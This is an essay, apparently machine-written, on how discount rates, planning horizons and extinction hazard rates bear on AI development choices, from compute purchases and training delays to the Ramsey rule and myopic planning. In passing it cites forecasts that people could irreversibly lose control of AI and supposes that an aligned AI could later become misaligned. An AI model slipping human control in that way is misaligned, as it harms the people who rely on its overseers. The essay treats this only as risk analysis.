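# Time horizons and discount rates in decisions about AI development

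## The decisions, and where time enters them

A discount rate is the percentage by which a decision-maker reduces the weight of a gain or loss for each year it is delayed. A planning horizon is the date after which the decision-maker ignores consequences. AI companies and governments use both when they weigh revenue this year, or medical benefits this decade, against later losses and the risk of catastrophe. Few write these numbers down, but their purchases and schedules imply them.

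Time matters most in four decisions: how much computing capacity to buy, when to start training a model, how to divide the capacity among competing uses, and how fast to advance. These decisions differ in who makes them and how far ahead that person must look.

### The four decisions

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. A company's executives decide how much of it to contract for. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, and contracts for its capacity often run for several years after it opens, so the company commits to payments well before it knows what customers will want. Mistakes about timing are expensive because the quantities grow quickly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI regulation, cites a doubling time of about six months for training compute since the early 2010s. If demand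 follows that trend, a company that misjudges the timing by one year will contract for about four times as much compute as it needs, or about a quarter of it.

A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model. The company chooses when to start it, typically some months ahead. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted time to improve security and alignment (making a system behave as people intend). He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press story on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,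 Part 2”*, estimated that it would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, since Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

A company can change how it divides its compute from week to week, but the effects last much longer. Compute that serves customers earns money today. Research on stronger models brings benefits when the next model is ready, and safety research can protect every model after that. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a lab running at full speed gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to stronger models and 5 percent to safety research, and each month of safety work at that share removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Gan fitted the 8.3 percent figure to other people's judgments, and nobody has measured it. Governments could also set the shares. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which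 Lifland belongs, has suggested minimums of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for stronger models.

No company controls the overall pace, since its rivals can keep going. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for pacing, which means deliberately holding AI capabilities below the fastest achievable speed. It proposes that companies first admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on common limits with government support, and that governments seek terms with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. These choices require planning years ahead, and people disagree about how many years. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities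 could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement.

### Present value and the planning horizon

To compare outcomes at different dates, economists convert them to present value: the amount now that a decision-maker would regard as equally good. For a benefit of size B that arrives in t years, at a yearly discount rate r,

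PV = B / (1 + r)^t

A payment of 100 in ten years is worth about 74 today at 3 percent, the rate Gan applies to the value of AI services. At 8.5 percent, which is closer to the return investors commonly require from a company, it is worth about 44. The gap is wider for a payment in thirty years, which is worth about 41 today at 3 percent and about 9 at 8.5 percent.

Under the same formula, a constant discount rate r puts most of the weight on roughly the next 1/r years. A benefit of 1 a year forever has a present value of 1/r. At 3 percent this is about 33, and the first 33 years supply 62 percent of it. At 8.5 percent it is about 12, and the first 12 years supply 62 percent. Benefits more than a century away make up 5 percent of the total at the lower rate and about 0.03 percent at the higher one.

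This rule of thumb assumes that the benefit stays level. If it grows at a yearly rate g that is below r, the total becomes 1/(r − g) and more of it comes from later years. With a 3 percent discount rate and 2 percent growth, the characteristic span is 100 years instead of 33. If growth matches or exceeds the discount rate forever, the sum has no limit, which is a problem for anyone who expects AI to raise growth a great deal.

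The quantity 1/r also appears in decisions about when to stop waiting. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, study a person who can collect a growing reward at any time but only once. The best rule is to wait until the reward's percentage growth rate falls to the discount rate, r, and then collect. A reward that starts at zero and grows by the same amount each year has a percentage growth rate of 1/t after t years, so the best time to collect it is at t = 1/r, or 20 years at a 5 percent discount rate.

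A planning horizon gives no weight to anything after a set date, whereas a discount rate reduces the weight gradually. One policy in Gan's model shows how much the cut-off can matter. A lab spends a year with all its compute in safety research, then resumes development but keeps its spare compute on safety, so customers get nothing until month 30. Over a two-year horizon, customers lose the entire value of the service. Over five years they lose 13 percent, because growing compute and better models put most of the value in the later years. A manager with a two-year horizon would reject the policy without comparing that loss to the danger the policy removes.

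### How a small hazard adds up

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here the event is often an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. The risk of such a catastrophe is called existential risk.

Suppose the hazard rate h is constant. Divide a period of t years into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − ht/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself n times, which approaches e^(−ht) as the slices shrink. The chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period is therefore

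1 − e^(−ht)

A hazard of 1 percent a year gives a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years, 39 percent over fifty and 63 percent over a century. Adding the yearly percentages would give 100 percent for the century, which is too high because the catastrophe can happen only once.

Monthly risks can look small but add up over a year. Gan considers a hazard of 0.01 a month, which compounds to about 11 percent over a year. The AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, that regulators cap each company's existential risk at 1 percent a month. If three companies were each at that cap for a year and their risks were independent, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 30 percent.

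When a hazard varies from month to month, the monthly hazards add up to a total H, and the probability that the event occurs is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during an 18-month sprint, or an H of 1.386. Three quarters of that danger falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest. The 75 percent is one group's judgment, and it is high compared with the medians of 5 to 10 percent that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers.

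A benefit B due in year t arrives only if no catastrophe comes first. With a constant hazard rate h and a discount rate r, its expected present value is B × e^(−ht) / (1 + r)^t, so the hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate.

### When the large benefits and dangers arrive

All these formulas require a date, and forecasters disagree widely about it. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They mean a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that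 Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil traced the disagreement over timelines to whether AI systems can keep making AI research more productive on a fixed stock of chips. If they can, progress could accelerate itself and compress ten years of advances into perhaps six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 percent. Other sceptics expect diminishing returns to prevent it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their case, including an argument that each unit of AI progress has cost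 more than the one before.

Both sides have changed their forecasts. The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, and by the end of that year its model's estimate for superintelligence was 2034, as The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported. Eleven months later the group was back to 2027. Erdil's forecast has changed too. Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opened under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". Forecasts that shift by years within a single year are a weak basis for any plan that works only if one date is right. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if nothing decisive happens in 2027.

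The effects of a laboratory milestone can also be delayed. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone inside a company will suddenly put everyone out of work. If so, the economic benefits will come later than the capability, but a loss of control might happen before customers adopt the technology.

Which horizon matters depends on which forecast is right. A benefit of 100 that arrives in one year is worth 97 at 3 percent and 92 at 8.5 percent, so on the AI Futures Project's dates a government and a company would value it almost alike. If it arrives in 2040, the figures are 66 and 32. A two-year planning horizon covers the crucial events on the first forecast but misses them on the second. The later date also leaves time for several rounds of data-centre contracts and some learning between them. The discount rate still matters if the date is early,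 because a catastrophe in 2027 would destroy everything that could have followed it, and how much that loss counts depends on the rate.

### Three standpoints

It also depends on whose losses count. A firm answers to investors, who can put their money elsewhere, so its natural discount rate is its cost of capital, the yearly return its lenders and investors require. A firm that uses this rate need not oppose delay. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares, then eleven days into trading, rose 15.9 percent on the day the company announced the postponed training run, though one day's price cannot show what investors thought of the delay itself.

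A government acting for living people looks further ahead, but only as far as their lifetimes. Delay harms some of these people, who will die before a cure arrives. Amodei writes of a father who died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. A catastrophe would deprive living people of the decades they have left.

An observer who counts all future people, and doesn't value them less merely because they are born later, might use a discount rate close to zero. At 0.1 percent a year, about 90 percent of the value of a steady benefit lies more than a century away.

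A simple calculation shows how much these standpoints can differ. Suppose an AI system would yield a constant benefit forever, but launching it carries a probability p of a catastrophe that destroys the benefit. At a discount rate of r, waiting a year divides the present value by 1 + r, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers p by more than r(1 − p). If p is 10 percent, the firm, with a discount rate of 8.5 percent, needs a reduction of about 7.7 percentage points to justify waiting. The government, at 3 percent, needs 2.7 points, and the observer, at 0.1 percent, needs 0.09. All three thresholds fall if the catastrophe would also destroy what people already have, but a firm has less reason to count that loss, because its shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

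## What a discount rate is made of

The firm, the government and the observer in that calculation differ only in their discount rates, and each rate is the sum of several parts. One part gives future welfare less weight simply because it comes later. Another gives extra consumption in the future less weight because people expect to be richer by then. Many governments and economists also include a part for the chance that a catastrophe will leave nobody to benefit. Fast growth from AI would multiply the part based on expected wealth without changing the part based on time alone. Two people who both discount at 3 percent, but for different reasons, can therefore agree about a power station and disagree sharply about AI.

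### The Ramsey rule

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save. His answer led to the formula that economists now use for a society's discount rate. The formula assumes a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for a whole society using a stated measure of welfare. The planner adds up everyone's welfare at every date, and may give later welfare less weight.

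Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a philosopher's survey that appeared in 2017 as *Discounting for Public Policy*, derives the rule from one question. What is the most consumption, k, that society should give up now to gain one unit in year t? Giving up k costs k × u′(c₀), where c₀ is what a person consumes today and u′ is marginal utility, the extra welfare from one more unit. The later unit adds u′(cₜ), which the planner multiplies by e^(−δt) if later welfare counts for less. The planner is indifferent when the loss equals the gain:

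k = e^(−δt) × u′(cₜ) / u′(c₀)

Economists usually assume that marginal utility falls by about η percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption, which means u′(c) = c^(−η). If consumption grows at a rate g, then cₜ = c₀e^(gt) and the ratio of marginal utilities is e^(−ηgt). So k = e^(−(δ + ηg)t), and a unit of consumption loses value at the yearly rate

r = δ + ηg

In this rule, r is the discount rate on consumption, and δ is pure time preference, which discounts later welfare only because it is later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the British government's manual on the subject, calls the ηg term the wealth effect. These formulas compound continuously, so they use e^(−rt) instead of 1/(1 + r)^t, though the two hardly differ at 3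 percent.

Tannira and Bettencourt reach the same condition from their rule about when to stop waiting. They treat each unit of savings as a reward that its owner could collect at any time. On the best path, the owner would gain nothing by collecting any unit earlier or later, so the return on saving must equal δ + ηg at every date.

With η at 1, an extra £100 is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and with η at 2 it is worth a quarter as much. Greaves describes a way for people to find their own η. Suppose a government can move money from a person with £50,000 to a person with £20,000, but some of it leaks away. Someone who would accept a leak of up to 60 percent has an η of 1, and someone who would accept up to 80 percent has an η of about 1.75. In the standard model η also measures aversion to risk, and the evidence from different settings conflicts. Greaves cites estimates of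 2 to 4 from people's insurance choices and 1.3 to 1.4 from British tax policy in the late 1990s.

Climate economics shows how much the inputs matter. The Stern Review, a British government report of 2007, called for immediate and widespread cuts in emissions, while the American economist William Nordhaus favoured a gradual start. Almost all of that disagreement came from their discount rates. A benefit a century away keeps about 25 percent of its value at Stern's rate and 0.7 percent at Nordhaus's. The table compares their inputs with those of the current British rule and the rule that *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended to the Treasury in June.

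| | δ (%) | η | g (%) | Other terms (%) | r (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | +0.1 for extinction | 1.4 |
| Nordhaus | 1 | 2 | 2 | none | 5 |
| UK government, current rule | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | +1 for catastrophe | 3.5 |
| Freeman and Groom | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | −0.5 for rare economic disasters | 1.875 |

Freeman and Groom round their result up to 2 percent and add 1 percentage point for the risk of ordinary projects, whose benefits tend to shrink when the economy does.

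### Whether later welfare should count for less

Ramsey thought δ should be zero. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, already held this view, and many later philosophers and economists agree. Their main argument is impartiality. Curing a headache is worth as much as curing an equally bad one in someone else, even if the two people live in different years. Over long periods, even a small δ departs greatly from this principle. At 1 percent a year, one person's welfare today counts as much as that of about 150 people living five centuries from now.

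Greaves adds an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, and her life would go slightly better in the next, with no effect on anyone else. The later life seems plainly better, but a planner with a positive δ may still prefer the earlier one. A positive δ also has other odd consequences. If it applies to the past as well as the future, a death in 1600 was far worse than a death today. If it applies only to the future, people will foreseeably regret choices that favored the earlier of two dates, because they will weigh the two equally once both have passed.

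Ramsey was less consistent than his paper suggests. He told a private Cambridge society that the eventual death of everything had a present value of "almost nothing" at compound discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorses the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was using his personal rate in the talk and a rate for public decisions in the paper. The distinction also matters for AI, because an executive's own impatience is no guide to what a government should do.

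The best-known argument for a positive δ is that a δ of zero would demand too much sacrifice. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on plausible assumptions, it would oblige people to save more than two thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer anyway. But the result depends heavily on η. In the simplest growth model, where savings earn a constant return and nothing else raises income, the best share of income to save when δ is zero is 1/η. That is two thirds when η is 1.5 and one third when η is 3. So someone who finds the sacrifice excessive can raise η and leave δ at zero.

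Arrow also argued that morality lets people favour those close to them, including those close in time. Critics reply that this concerns what people are obliged to do, and that future welfare is still just as valuable. Another argument for a positive δ is mathematical. If the future is infinite and δ is zero, the sum of welfare may have no limit, and then the planner cannot rank the options. Any positive δ fixes this when welfare has a maximum. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that even a vanishingly small δ is enough, so the argument doesn't justify choosing 1 percent over a trillionth of a percent.

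Beard and Kaczmarek offer a more unusual defence in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. In their example, miners are trapped in two shafts, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from shaft A to shaft B. Rescuers in A can help miners in either shaft, but rescuers in B can help only those in B. If every rescuer cared equally about everyone, the miners in B would receive more help, so the rescuers in A should help the miners in their own shaft first. People alive now are like the miners in shaft A, because later generations cannot reach back to help them.

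This argument is reasonable for poverty or disease, which later and richer people can also tackle. It fails for extinction this century, because nobody born afterwards could prevent it. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves think that a preference for present welfare probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

The case for a δ near zero is therefore strong for an observer who counts all future people. A government acting for living people has more room to use a higher δ, since part of its job is to serve their attachments and preferences. Freeman and Groom keep δ at 0.5 percent for Britain, though they say that good measurements of social preferences are scarce.

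### Reading the rate from behaviour and markets

Many economists would rather observe a discount rate than argue about one, but the observed rates differ enormously. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a review of experiments in which people discounted at an average of 33 percent a year, while models of whole economies typically use about 5 percent. People's choices also don't reveal δ by itself because, as Tannira and Bettencourt point out, a person who expects a reward to grow slowly behaves exactly like a person who discounts it quickly. Someone who takes money now rather than later may be impatient, doubt that they will be paid later, or expect a pay rise.

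Nordhaus relied on market returns, which he put at around 6 percent after inflation. Stern's low rate seemed inconsistent with those returns. With growth of 1.3 percent and η at 1, even a market rate of 4 percent would imply a δ of 2.7 percent. Nordhaus argued that a government should not fund a project returning 2 percent when the same money could earn 6 percent elsewhere.

Greaves replies that whether a project is better than consumption today and whether it is better than other investments are separate questions. Suppose the Ramsey rule gives 1.4 percent, a project returns 3 percent and other investments return 6 percent. The project is better than spending the money on consumption today but worse than the other investments. The market rate settles only the second question. A market return also counts only what the investor receives, so the return on a data centre omits any danger it creates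 for other people. The comparison with market returns cannot be used at all for extinction, because no investment fund could compensate the people who would have lived.

Another defence of market rates is that people show by their saving how much they care about the future, and a democratic government should respect that. But how much people discount their own old age doesn't show how much they care about other people's lives. Economists also disagree about whom a government serves. Stephen Marglin held that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens, while Arthur Pigou called the state a trustee for the unborn. The rate for AI policy can include the public's impatience on Marglin's view, but mostly cannot on Pigou's.

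The choice of method currently makes little difference in Britain. Freeman and Groom's version of the Ramsey rule gives 1.875 percent, and inflation-protected government bonds yielded between 1.7 and 2.2 percent in June 2026, depending on their maturity. A firm has less choice because its lenders and shareholders set its cost of capital, partly through the interest rates on its debt.

### What happens when growth reaches 30 percent

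If δ is 1 percent, η is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent, and a consumption gain ten years away keeps 74 percent of its value. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, the discount rate would be 31 percent, and the same gain would keep 4.5 percent of its value. After ten years of such growth people would be about 20 times richer, so an extra unit of consumption would matter to them about a twentieth as much, and pure time preference would reduce its value by another tenth. With η at 2 and the same growth, the gain would keep only 0.2 percent. These figures assume continuous compounding; with yearly compounding, the 4.5 percent would be 6.7 percent.

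This should affect interest rates today. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that short AI timelines would make real interest rates high whether or not the AI was aligned, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or to die soon. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) relates long-term asset prices to the same two motives for saving less. Since long-term rates were low, Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. The British yields of June 2026 still support the same conclusion. With δ at 1 percent and η at 1, a yield of 2 percent fits growth of about 1 percent. But those yields predate November's shorter forecasts, and they reflect bondholders' expectations, which may be wrong.

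Distant deaths can remain important even when the discount rate on consumption is high. A person who dies loses the welfare of living, u(c), while an extra unit of consumption adds u′(c). As people get richer, u(c) rises and u′(c) falls, so they will give up more consumption for the same reduction in the risk of death. The money value of a year of life therefore grows, and this growth offsets the wealth effect in the discount rate.

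The British Treasury discounts most benefits at 3.5 percent a year but health at 1.5 percent, because the 2 percentage points for rising wealth do not apply to health. Freeman and Groom would prefer to convert health into money, increase its value by about 2 percent a year, and discount the result at the usual 3.5 percent. The two methods give practically the same answer.

In the AI example, suppose the money value of a year of life rises in proportion to consumption. It then grows 20-fold in ten years while the discount factor shrinks 22-fold, so saving a year of life ten years from now is worth about 90 percent as much as saving one now. A consumption gain ten years from now is worth 4.5 percent as much as the same gain now. The economist Charles Jones has built models of growth and existential risk around this difference. It also means that the 3 percent rate Nick Bostrom uses in a model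 of when to launch superintelligence is high if it applies to years of life.

Another reason not to apply 31 percent to everything is that the Ramsey rule values small changes to a future that is otherwise fixed. A decision that might cause explosive growth or extinction changes the future itself, so a planner has to compare total welfare along each path. Freeman and Groom recommend such a full welfare analysis for the largest and most transformational public projects.

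The rule also assumes that everyone alive at a given time consumes the same amount. If most of the growth goes to people who own AI companies, others may see much less than 30 percent. For someone whose consumption has not changed after ten years, an extra unit keeps 90 percent of its value. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to discounting the welfare of badly off future people merely because their contemporaries are rich. Tarsney's *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* concludes more generally that over long periods a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the moral considerations behind it.

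Growth could also turn negative, which would make extra consumption more valuable in the future than now. Freeman and Groom apply this reasoning to projects that are most beneficial in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics. They recommend a discount rate of 1.5 percent for these, half the rate for ordinary projects. They do not discuss AI safety work, but it seems to qualify if it does the most good when things go badly.

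### When nobody knows the right rate

Nobody knows whether the growth rate will be 2 percent or 30 percent, so nobody knows whether the discount rate should be 3 percent or 31 percent. Averaging the two gives 17 percent, but Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that this is the wrong average. What matters is the expected present value of a benefit, so one should average the discount factors, e^(−rt), and then work out which single rate would give the same result:

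R(t) = −(1/t) × ln(p₁e^(−r₁t) + p₂e^(−r₂t))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the rates r₁ and r₂. The table gives the present value of a benefit of 100 when 3 percent and 31 percent are equally likely.

| Years away | At 3% | At 31% | Average | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 73.3 | 85.2 | 16.0% |
| 10 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 39.3 | 9.3% |
| 50 | 22.3 | under 0.001 | 11.2 | 4.4% |
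| 100 | 5.0 | under 0.001 | 2.5 | 3.7% |

After fifty years the high-rate case contributes almost nothing to the average, which is then about half the low-rate value. Halving a value once has less effect on the yearly rate as the period gets longer, so the equivalent rate falls towards 3 percent, the lowest rate that has any probability.

The economist Christian Gollier noticed that an equally natural calculation gives the opposite answer. It carries the cost forward to the date of the benefit instead of bringing the benefit back to the present. The factors to average are then e^(rt), and the highest rate dominates the average. In the same example, the equivalent rate is about 25 percent after ten years and rises towards 31 percent over longer periods.

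Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). Neither calculation had allowed for a unit of consumption being worth less in futures where people are rich. When they weighted each possible future by the marginal utility of consumption in it, both methods gave the same rate, which declined towards the lowest possible value. Weitzman's original formula is exactly right when η is 1, as in the table.

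The result holds only if the difference between the possible rates is permanent or very long-lasting. Weitzman also assumed a small investment whose payoff does not depend on which future occurs. This assumption fits a flood barrier better than an AI company. If a data centre earns most of its money in the world with 30 percent growth, its owner cannot discount those earnings at the 3 percent rate that applies in the other world.

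Governments have adopted the general idea. The UK government, for example, uses 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent after that. It is less clear whether the same averaging should apply to moral uncertainty, such as being torn between a δ of 0 and a δ of 1 percent. If it should, the zero rate would dominate over long enough horizons. But Greaves notes that some philosophers think people should act on the moral view they find most likely, and others think moral uncertainty makes no difference to what people should do.

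### The chance that nobody will be left

Even planners who set δ at zero usually allow for extinction, since welfare that never occurs has no value. A constant hazard rate h acts like an addition to the discount rate, so the rule becomes

r = δ + ηg + h

Stern assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, which compounds to 9.5 percent over a century. The British allowance for catastrophe is ten times higher. If it covered only extinction, humanity would probably not last the century, so it makes more sense as a broad allowance for disasters.

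A hazard belongs in the discount rate only if the decision doesn't change it. A government comparing two railway lines can discount both for the chance of an asteroid impact. Beard and Kaczmarek, following the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, say that when a decision does change the hazard, the planner should count all the welfare that extinction would destroy as a loss in evaluating the decision.

Suppose civilisation produces one unit of welfare a year, δ is 0.1 percent, and a safety programme would permanently halve an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year. Without the programme, the future is worth 1/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 91 years of welfare. With it, the future is worth 1/(0.001 + 0.005), or about 167 years, so the programme adds about 76 years of welfare.

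A planner who discounts at 1.1 percent both with and without the programme will find that the programme adds nothing, because the rate still includes the hazard that the programme removes. Another mistake is to calculate how much the programme improves the chance of survival in each year and then discount those improvements at 1.1 percent. This counts the hazard twice, in the survival chances and in the rate, and cuts the programme's apparent value from 76 to about 15. The correct method uses a separate survival curve for each option and discounts welfare at δ alone.

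A constant hazard also poorly describes a danger concentrated in a short period. In Gan's scenario of an 18-month sprint, the total hazard of 1.386 averages 92 percent a year. Adding that figure to a permanent discount rate would give the 2030s almost no value, even though it applies only to the sprint.

### Does a greater danger weaken the case for prevention?

The economists Growiec and Prettner argue that acknowledging the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Their argument depends on a difference between one person's death and everyone's.

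In Growiec and Prettner's model, each person faces a chance m of dying in each period, and humanity faces a chance M of extinction. A selfish person gives the next period a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m), so both risks lower the weight in the same way. Someone who cares about their whole family line also counts births, at a rate b, which makes the weight (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). If births exactly replace deaths, the weight reduces to 1 − M, and only the risk of extinction still counts. A social planner reaches the same weight in the long run. Growiec and Prettner also work out the weight for a gene, which only about half of a person's children inherit. In that case, the risk of individual death still counts in part.

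Suppose m is 1 percent and M rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. The selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.1 to 2.1 percent, while the family line's rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, eleven times its earlier level. So the people who care most about their descendants have the largest proportional change. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes. They call the effect destabilising because neglect raises the danger, which makes people more impatient.

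The algebra is right, but the model contains no decision about prevention, because M is constant and fixed outside the model. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk, and for AI policy that exception is the main case. Whether a greater danger weakens the incentive then depends on how much of the danger the measure removes. The table gives the present value of three permanent reductions in the risk, assuming one unit of welfare a year and a δ of 1 percent.

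| Yearly extinction hazard | Cut it by 0.1 points | Halve it | Remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 7.6 | 90.9 |

Removing the hazard entirely is worth more when the hazard is high. Reducing it by a tenth of a percentage point is worth far less in that case, because the remaining danger will probably destroy whatever the reduction saves. This real version of the paradox applies to a laboratory that makes its own models slightly safer while its rivals run much larger risks. The value of halving the hazard rises and then falls as the hazard increases, peaking at a hazard of about 1.4 percent.

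If the risk comes from a single transition and the world is fairly safe afterwards, the value of removing it is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the value of everything that follows, so doubling the probability doubles the value of prevention. Growiec and Prettner's paradox is still plausible as a description of how people think, and it applies to other long-term investments, such as pensions, which lose value when people expect to die. But it gives a planner no reason to spend less on AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the same economists, concludes that society spends far too little on it, even if welfare rises only with the logarithm of consumption.

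### Whether the danger ever ends

For someone whose δ is zero, the discount rate on welfare is just the extinction hazard, so the value of the future depends on how long that hazard lasts. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, often assume that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be safe if it survives. Critics within the movement reply that the danger will never go away, so the discount rate is not zero. They argue that nuclear weapons and engineered viruses will still exist in later centuries, and that new technologies will keep creating threats while old ones become cheaper and easier to obtain. Even a well-aligned AI might later become misaligned or come under the control of people who would misuse it.

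The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6. Suppose the risk eventually settles at about 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly a tenth of today's level according to an estimate somewhat lower than Ord's. Humanity could then expect to last about another 8,200 years, with about a trillion more people born in that time. That is far fewer people than longtermists usually describe. If nobody can change the long-run risk, preventing a catastrophe today is worth only those 8,200 years.

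The main reply uses the same reasoning as Weitzman's. A civilisation with advanced technology might reach a stable state in which the hazard is close to zero. It could detect and block new diseases, spread beyond Earth, and use AI to enforce treaties that every country can verify. Even a small chance of reaching that state greatly lengthens humanity's expected future. Suppose there is an even chance that the hazard stays at 1 in 10,000 a year, which gives an expected future of 10,000 years, or falls to 1 in a million per century, which gives 100 million. The average is about 50 million years. To bring the safe case's contribution down to 10,000 years, a critic would have to be 99.99 percent sure that humanity will never become that safe.

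Critics can dispute how safe the safe state would be. If hostile AI systems still posed a risk of 1 percent per century, the expected duration would fall back to about 10,000 years. Defenders answer that a rogue system that appeared in a world full of trustworthy AI would be heavily outnumbered and have no spare resources to grow on. Nobody has tested either claim, and both depend on institutions that do not yet exist. The reply also depends on multiplying a very large number by a guessed probability, and many people distrust that way of making decisions. Preventing an extinction this decade secures the long future only if the survivors reach safety before something else wipes them out.

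Still, the reply shows that a permanent hazard is not certain enough to use as a fixed discount rate. Even a moderate chance of lasting safety makes the expected future very long. The dispute matters most when comparing the prevention of extinction with other causes, such as curing malaria, where it changes the stakes by a factor of thousands. It matters much less when deciding how fast to develop AI. If a launch carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, someone who accepts the critics' hazard of 0.01 percent a year should still wait a year if doing so cuts the launch risk by more than about 0.01 percentage points.

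## When short-sighted choices lead to poor long-run results

A discount rate can only reduce the weight of later consequences that the decision-maker has noticed. A myopic policy leaves later consequences out altogether and selects whatever is best for the current period. A decision-maker who follows such a policy loses nothing in some problems, but in others forgoes almost everything they could have gained.

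### A lab with three periods

Suppose a lab has 10 units of compute in each of three periods. A unit used for products earns 1 immediately. A unit used for research in the first period earns nothing immediately but adds 1 to earnings in each of the two later periods. Research in the second period would only break even, so the example leaves it out. A lab that considers one period at a time does no research, because products always earn more now, and it earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. A lab that plans all three periods together uses all its first-period compute for research and earns 0 + 20 + 20 = 40.

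Impatience can also lead a lab to skip research, but only if it is extreme. Research gives up 1 now in return for 1 in each of the next two periods, so at a discount rate of r per period it breaks even when

1 = 1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)²

The solution is a discount rate of about 62 percent per period. If a period lasts a year, that is more than seven times the 8.5 percent return that investors might require from a company. A lab that discounts at 50 percent per period is very impatient, but it still does the research because it counts the later output. The discount rate makes no difference to a myopic lab, which ignores later output.

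A short planning horizon can keep a lab from choosing research even when its discount rate is low. A lab that plans only for this period and the next compares a payoff of 1 now from products with a payoff of 1 next period from research, so it chooses products at any positive discount rate. Making a new two-period plan every period doesn't help, because the payoff that would justify research always falls just outside the plan.

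| How the lab decides | Units put into research | Total output, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| One period at a time | 0 | 30 |
| Two periods at a time, any positive discount rate | 0 | 30 |
| All three periods, discounting at 50% | 10 | 40 |
| All three periods, discounting at 70% | 0 | 30 |

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, make a similar distinction for AI systems that learn by trial and error. The evaluation horizon is part of the problem and determines how much later rewards matter. The programmer chooses the planning horizon, which can differ from the evaluation horizon. Tannira and Bettencourt treat a myopic agent as the limiting case of an infinitely high discount rate. That is mathematically correct, but patient people also use myopic rules, sometimes by mistake and sometimes because the rule works.

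The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, shows when it works:

V(s) = max over a of [ reward(a) + β × V(s′) ]

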